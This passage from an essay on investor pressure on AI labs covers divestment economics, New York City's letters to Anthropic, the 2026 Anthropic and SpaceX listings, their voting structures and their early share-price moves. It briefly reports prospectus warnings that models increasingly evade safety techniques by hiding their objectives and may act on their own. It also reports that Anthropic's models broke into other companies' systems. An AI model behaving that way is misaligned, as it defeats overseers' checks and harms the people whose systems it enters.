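| Another investor takes over the $8 billion on the same terms | $20 billion | Almost none |
| A substitute joins, but the valuation falls by 10% for everyone | $20 billion | Existing owners give up another 0.17% of the company, worth about $2 billion |
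| Nobody replaces the backer | $12 billion | Cash lasts 1.7 months less than planned |
| Nobody replaces the backer, and half of the remaining money leaves too | $6 billion | Cash lasts 3 months less than planned |

The last case is plausible because smaller investors often rely on a large investor's judgement. If they don't know why it withdrew, they may suspect it found something worse than bad publicity.

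A lab that loses $8 billion of investment keeps the shares it would have sold, so it isn't $8 billion poorer. The loss hurts the lab because it can't buy as much computing power. If this lowers its chance of winning a $10 trillion prize from 10% to 9.9%, its expected loss is $10 billion.

Now suppose the backer would stay if the lab granted a demand that costs $5 billion. The lab should refuse if it is confident of finding a substitute at the 10% discount, which would cost its owners only $2 billion. With these figures, it should concede if the chance of finding a substitute is below about 63%. The campaign therefore has most power late in the negotiations, when the lab has little time to find another backer, and against a lab that is running out of cash.

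### Attempts up to December 2026

Some large investors had raised concerns about AI long before the labs began to go public. In November 2023 Bloomberg's *‘AI Blowback’ Angst Grips ESG Fund Managers Who Bet Big on Tech* reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund had told companies to take AI's "severe and uncharted" risks seriously. The fund manager Fidelity International was among those discussing a "kill switch" with developers. New York City's largest pension fund for municipal employees said it was monitoring how the companies it owned used AI. These investors were mainly concerned with large technology groups, and they were asking questions rather than withdrawing money.

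Public pension funds became more confrontational in 2026. In May, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, and two other public investment officials wrote to SpaceX, the owner of the former xAI, according to a press release from his office (NYC Comptroller, 2026). The three, who represented more than $1 trillion of assets, objected that SpaceX's planned governance would favour its managers more than that of any company of its size ever listed in the United States. SpaceX listed the following month.

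In October, Levine made a more ambitious demand, asking Dario Amodei to pause Anthropic's listing until the company had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. He also gave a financial reason, warning that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

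Levine had little money to threaten Anthropic with. The city's funds held about $7 million of exposure to the company through private equity, roughly 0.002% of their $330 billion. The listing would also make the city a larger shareholder. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* explains that New York tracks the Russell 3000, a share index that Anthropic was expected to join. A spokesperson said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors". The city would have had to change how it invests before it could boycott the shares.

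Two days after the date of Levine's letter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported, relaying a post on X, that Anthropic had responded by opening a line of communication with him. On 15 October Anthropic also announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have the same access to its systems as staff. The letter probably didn't cause this decision, because it was only a day old and Amodei had already promised in September to bring in outside evaluators.

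In early November Levine renewed his warning and added concerns about shareholders' rights, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Others joined him just before the listing. Officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to sell shares, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO* reported that more than 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling the company reckless. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged potential buyers to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones.

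Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on 19 November, five weeks after Levine's first letter. Its shares rose 17% on their first day, and public pension funds were among those that profited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). The warnings may have kept some buyers away, but not enough of them to stop the sale.

This was a difficult test for the campaigners. A share offering open to thousands of investors is close to the conditions in Berk and van Binsbergen's model where each investor's refusal matters least. Levine was also asking Anthropic for a very large concession, to postpone raising tens of billions of dollars. The main backer of a private round might have had more effect by asking only for an outside audit.

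### Who is left when careful investors leave

A campaign that drives out investors who worry about safety could leave a lab to investors who don't. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore recommend keeping or buying shares and using them to influence managers. Their argument applies most clearly to an investor with a board seat or a large block of votes, because whoever replaces that investor might use the same power to demand faster releases.

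Many investors in AI labs don't have enough votes to decide who runs them. Even Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, and the founders control a majority of the votes on most matters. If a safety-minded investor without that power leaves, it makes little difference to who runs the lab, though managers may lose someone whose advice they trusted.

New owners also don't necessarily behave worse. Green and Vallee cite research which found that when companies sold polluting factories because of environmental concerns, pollution didn't change under the new owners, though that is still a poor result for divestment.

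Anthropic at least warned investors in its prospectus that it could slow or stop development if the risks exceeded its safeguards, Al Bayan reports. In June it had already argued publicly that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, according to *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). Those who bought shares after reading this may not share the campaigners' concerns, but they had either accepted the possibility of a pause or thought it too unlikely to matter.

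Investors can also make new money conditional on a change, as SoftBank did in 2025 when it tied part of its investment to OpenAI's restructuring. An investor could likewise require an outside audit or a minimum period of safety testing. It would have to leave, and lose its influence, only if the lab refused. The lab would take the condition seriously only if it believed the investor was willing to leave and hard to replace.

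## What changes when a lab is listed on the stock market

Until November 2026, only investors chosen by Anthropic could buy new shares in the company. Now anyone can buy shares and sell them the same day. If private ownership protected labs from reputational pressure, listing should remove much of that protection. But SpaceX and Anthropic, which both listed in 2026, did so in ways that left shareholders little power over managers. Share prices have so far responded more to signs of which labs are ahead in AI than to public criticism.

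### Two record listings

SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June by selling shares at $135 each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* puts the total at $85.7 billion, probably because it includes extra shares taken by the banks that ran the sale. The price jumped to more than $200, fell to about $108 and was back near $135 by mid-November, according to WGCU.

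Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83 because demand was strong. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. Hindustan Times reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares, about 24 million of which came from existing shareholders. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The underwriters then bought more, which lifted the total to $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were due to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

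At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the $93.5 billion sale covered only about 6% of Anthropic. Some staff could also sell from the first day, but most of the other owners had to wait. A small group of buyers and sellers therefore set the price, which tends to make it more volatile and lets managers more easily dismiss a fall as noise.

The sale also made Anthropic less dependent on investors. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and the sale nearly doubled that, not counting fees and spending since. Anthropic now has a daily share price, but it may not need to sell more shares for years.

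### What a listed lab has to put up with

A scandal at a private lab can pass before the next funding round, but managers at a listed lab see investors' reaction within minutes. So do its staff, many of whom own shares. Anthropic lets employees sell another portion of their shares after each earnings announcement, so bad news just before one of those dates could lower the price they get.

The founders have even more at stake. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, counting some stock options, according to a table in Financial Express. He sold about 3.4 million to the underwriters. At $83 each, the rest were worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him $2 billion on paper. His shares were valuable before the listing too, but a private valuation would not have reflected that loss the same day.

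Listed companies must also publish their results every quarter. After the QuitGPT boycott, OpenAI could announce "over 50 million" subscribers without saying how many had cancelled. A listed lab has less room to be vague about revenue, although it needn't report how many people cancelled or why. A boycott would still have to be large to be noticeable in the results. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.9 billion in the third quarter, so a campaign that cost it $100 million that quarter would have reduced revenue by about 0.6%, much less than the company's normal quarterly growth.

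Disclosure rules also let critics complain to regulators about what a company has left out. SOC Investment Group, an organisation that presses companies on behalf of shareholders, did this before SpaceX listed. In a letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group pointed out that SpaceX's filing did not mention a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff left. The group asked whether SpaceX should have tested if xAI was still worth the value recorded in SpaceX's accounts.

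Investors can sue a company that misleads them. Suppose a listed lab hides a security breach, and its shares fall from $100 to $90 when the truth comes out. People who bought 500 million shares in the meantime could claim roughly $10 a share, or $5 billion. If the lab had disclosed the breach at once, its shares might have fallen as far, but those buyers would have no such claim. The threat of a lawsuit therefore strongly discourages a listed lab from concealing harm, but does much less to discourage it from causing harm.

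### What the companies warned investors about

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks to its business. Anthropic's had 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. SpaceX's had 38 pages about risks out of more than 250.

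Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its staff shared this concern. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company considered its models increasingly good at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives.

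Several of the warnings describe reputational pressure directly:

- A serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong.
- The dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever won in court, and customers might delay purchases or decide against them.
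- People might object to Anthropic's positions on political and social questions, or to its failure to take one, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.
- Local opposition to data centres could lead to new rules and charges.

SpaceX's warnings were more specific, because xAI had already had a scandal. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX had warned in a draft prospectus that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into Grok's sexualized images. SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could attract regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. It estimated that it could lose about $530 million from pending legal matters, only some of which related to Grok. Even the full amount is 0.03% of SpaceX's value when it listed,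 but losing a large national market could cost much more.

SpaceX's other warning about reputation was that Musk's public statements could move its share price even when they had nothing to do with rockets, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). The same thing had happened to Tesla's shares in 2025.

These warnings are poor evidence of how likely the companies thought each risk was. A company that mentions a danger in its prospectus is harder to sue if it happens, so its lawyers have reason to include every risk they can think of. Prospectuses have probably also grown longer in general. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's had 50,400, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

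Still, the warnings may affect how the shares respond to bad news. Investors bought the shares above the planned price range after Anthropic had told them its models might act on their own and cause harm. An incident that merely confirms the warning should lower the price less than one that makes investors think the danger is greater than they had assumed.

Tyler Johnston raised the problem that quoting lab leaders' warnings against them in pressure campaigns gives them a reason to stop issuing warnings. But the legal value of those warnings gives a listed lab a reason to keep mentioning catastrophe, even if its public-relations staff might prefer that it stopped.

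Anthropic may be more vulnerable to a safety scandal than other labs because it uses its reputation for safety to attract business customers. In King's data, boycotts of well-regarded companies drew far more press coverage, and reporters would be especially interested in a scandal at a company that advertises its caution.

### Who can outvote whom

Shareholders of an ordinary listed company can replace its directors, who can then replace its chief executive. At SpaceX and Anthropic, shareholders need the consent of the people already in control to replace the directors.

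SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board on their own, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk holds most of the Class B shares, and Moneywise estimated that he would have about 79% of all votes after the listing.

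Anthropic's arrangement has five classes of shares, only one of which is for sale to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also traces some of it to the New York Times. The main parts are:

- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to be experts with no financial interest in the company.
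- **The seven founders** jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them decide, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains.
- **Public investors** have one vote per share and divide the remaining 49.9% with the other owners of ordinary shares, including the founders.
- **Strategic partners** mainly hold shares without votes, and employees have a special class that votes only on certain limited matters.

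| Decision | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Musk, through his Class B shares |
| Remaining directors | Any four of the seven founders | Musk, with about 79% of votes |
| Shareholder resolutions | Any four of the seven founders | Musk, with about 79% of votes |

Anthropic's founders together own about a tenth of the company but have 50.1% of the votes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, they could sell shares without losing any of those votes, because their voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own and new shares cannot dilute it. Musk's control depends more on his shares, and he would lose it if he sold enough of them.

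Anthropic also told investors that its structure makes an unwanted takeover more difficult. One of the main reasons managers of listed companies worry about a low share price is that a bidder might buy the company cheaply and dismiss them, and Anthropic's structure makes this less likely. It also reduces the threat that causes amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's account, where a board gives up its social aims to keep such bidders away.

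Shareholders will not gain control quickly even after the founders leave. Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups that serve three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors each year. Reuters, cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, contrasts this with large American companies, most of which now elect all their directors every year.

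Campaigners could in principle achieve more by appealing to the trust than to the shareholders. The trustees lose no money when the share price falls, but they are supposed to care whether Anthropic develops AI responsibly. If critics convinced them that Anthropic was not doing so, the trustees could replace most of the board, and the founders' votes could not prevent it.

Doing so might be as difficult as it was for OpenAI's board in 2023, which had the legal power to dismiss Altman but gave in when staff and investors resisted. The trust itself may also not be fully secure, since Fortune (2026) reported in June, before Anthropic published its prospectus, that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. If that power survived the listing and depends on a general shareholder vote, the founders could block its use or supply most of the votes for it.

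Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds could defend the decision more easily in court as a result. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares for this reason.

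Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue Anthropic for neglecting its purpose as a public benefit corporation, but listing has made it much cheaper for them to qualify. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of it to sue, which at Anthropic would cost about $30 billion. In a listed one, $2 million of shares is enough. A campaign group could afford that, although courts give directors wide freedom in balancing the different interests.

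### Amodei's promise to resist pressure

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. He continued, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." In context, this most naturally reads as a promise to resist anyone who wants Anthropic to move faster, such as shareholders hoping for higher sales or an administration that wants unrestricted military use of Claude.

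But the promise also covers pressure from critics. A consumer boycott is business pressure, and Mark Levine's request to postpone the listing was political. Senator Elizabeth Warren's October letter to Amodei, which warned that the listing could bring risk into the financial system, was political too (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A company that kept this promise in full would ignore safety campaigners as firmly as impatient investors, unless they persuaded it that they were right.

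Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that the listing had strengthened the company's finances, and that this had strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. This is close to the insulation claim, and he presents it as a point in Anthropic's favour. He sees investors' money as freeing the company to follow its own judgement. Whether the public benefits depends on how good that judgement is, since the same money would also help the company persist in a mistake.

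The promise was easy for Anthropic to make on a day when its shares had risen 17%. It would be more credible if the company delayed an important model after a bad quarter, while its shares were falling and its rivals were releasing their own.

### What Alphabet's shares did in 2023 and 2024

Google's parent, Alphabet, had a daily share price long before Anthropic did, and it has twice lost tens of billions of dollars in market value in one day after an embarrassing AI failure. The comparison below uses Li's simpler method, subtracting the change in the Nasdaq Composite, a broad, technology-heavy share index, from the change in Alphabet's share price.

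| Episode | Alphabet | Nasdaq Composite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's mistake, 8 February 2023 | −7.7% | −1.7% | −6.0 points |
| Gemini's images, 26 February 2024 | −4.4% | −0.1% | −4.3 points |

In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, falsely claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The mistake harmed nobody and would have cost little to correct, but Alphabet's shareholders lost about $100 billion. The day before the shares fell, Microsoft had presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology, and investors were already worried that Google might lose its lead in search. The error suggested to them that Google had rushed out an inferior product.

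The 2024 episode was closer to a campaign over a company's values. Google's Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and conservatives accused the company of political bias. Google stopped the model from generating pictures of people on Thursday 22 February. Alphabet's shares fell sharply the following Monday, and the delay makes the fall harder to attribute to the images alone. Investors may have been worried about Google's competitive position, either because they feared users would stop trusting the company or because they doubted its managers could release a reliable AI product.

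Both falls were much larger than the 0.46% average that King found for boycotts. So a listed company's shares can react strongly to bad AI news, but in these cases investors could also have read the news as a sign that the company was falling behind. Accusing a lab of recklessness with a very powerful model may have the opposite effect, because it tells investors that the model is very powerful.

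### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within four trading days, then reached a record high about a week later. On the days in the table below, they also moved very differently from the market. The market figure for 23 November is for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, and the other rows use the Nasdaq Composite.

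| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Index | Difference | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November | About −1% | +5.8% | About −7 points | Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| 24 November | −6.5% | −1.5% | −5.0 points | Renewed doubts about AI spending |
| 30 November | +15.9% | +1.5% | +14.4 points | Encryption research, an analyst's recommendation and index funds' buying |
| 3 December | About +8% | About +0.1% | About +8 points | Joint statement on encryption |

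The first date stands out most because Anthropic missed a rally that lifted most AI shares. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, linked its weakness to the number of shares coming onto the market and to the company's governance. These concerns would hurt shareholders' confidence, but they aren't a judgement about safety. Huang's return may also have been worse news for Anthropic than for chip companies, since he strongly favours open-weight models, which users can download and run without paying a company like Anthropic.

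The next day, the shares closed at $81.91, below their offer price for the first time. *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, quotes analysts who thought Anthropic had sold too many shares at too high a price, or feared cheaper competitors. It also mentions higher interest rates and the election of politicians sceptical of data centres. Only the last of these has much to do with public hostility.

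If that month's protest at Anthropic's headquarters and the experts' warning to investors lowered the share price, other price movements obscured the effect. A fall in a market index or a rumour about competition could move the shares by 5% in a day, ten times the average effect of a boycott in King's data.

With a price this volatile, even researchers would struggle to detect the effect of ordinary campaigns. If the difference between Anthropic's return and the market's typically varies by 5 percentage points a day, they would need about 100 similar campaigns to distinguish an average one-day effect of 1% from chance. Managers who look at the share price after a protest usually won't be able to tell whether the protest affected it.

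The recovery is more informative about how investors read alarming news. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers describing theoretical attacks on two widely used encryption algorithms that protect things like bank transfers and private messages. It later joined seven other technology companies in urging organisations to adopt stronger encryption quickly. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* linked the rise in Anthropic's shares on 3 December to this work. Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell about 11% that day, while shares in several cybersecurity companies rose about 13%.

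Investors apparently treated research that could threaten other people's security as a sign of commercial strength. In the earlier valuation model, the research may have raised their estimate of Anthropic's chance of winning the race. But CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site, and its explanation leaves out other reasons to buy the shares. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* reports that analysts at the investment bank Baird recommended them on 30 November with a target of $125. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its main indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy.

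Index funds could become an important buffer against reputational pressure. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that they might buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, worth about $28 billion at the offer price. Like New York City's pension funds, they can't easily sell in protest, so the more of Anthropic they own, the fewer shareholders can leave after a scandal. They can vote, but that gives them little power at Anthropic.

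Some evidence also predates the listing. Over the summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Its valuation still rose 55%, from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion in November. Run-rate revenue grew by about 45% over the same months, which explains much of the increase. The valuation might have risen further without the breaches, but they did not scare investors away.

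### Resolutions that cannot win

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting, such as one asking for a report on AI safety. Most of these are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that passes. But they still give critics a formal hearing and a published vote, which critics of a private lab don't get.

A resolution's support depends heavily on who controls the company. The table shows the highest share of votes a resolution could receive if the founders voted against it and all other shareholders voted for it. At Anthropic, this is about 45% rather than 49.9% because the founders also own roughly a tenth of the ordinary shares.

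| Company | Votes under founders' control | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | About 79% | About 21% |
| Meta | About 61% | About 39% |
| Anthropic | About 55% | About 45% |
| Alphabet | Just over 50% | Just under 50% |
| Microsoft | Almost none | Almost 100% |

In 2024, resolutions asking Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation each won roughly a sixth of the vote. Because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, that result means at least two-fifths of the votes outside his control were in favour. At Microsoft, where no shareholder has such control, the same result would have meant that about five-sixths of outside shareholders' votes were against.

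A resolution can have some influence without passing. Ion Bogdan Vasi and Brayden King found that environmental activism by shareholders raised analysts' perceptions of a company's environmental risk more than protests and boycotts by outsiders did. They also found that companies analysts considered riskier tended to perform worse financially. Analysts may take a shareholder's complaint more seriously because the shareholder loses money if an unfair complaint damages the company.

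It is uncertain how well this applies to AI labs. Analysts could learn something from a resolution about pollution that a company had kept quiet. They would learn less from one about the possible dangers of Anthropic's models, which the company has already explained at length. A narrower resolution, such as one aimed at making Anthropic report how often it released a model over its safety staff's objections, could give them new information.
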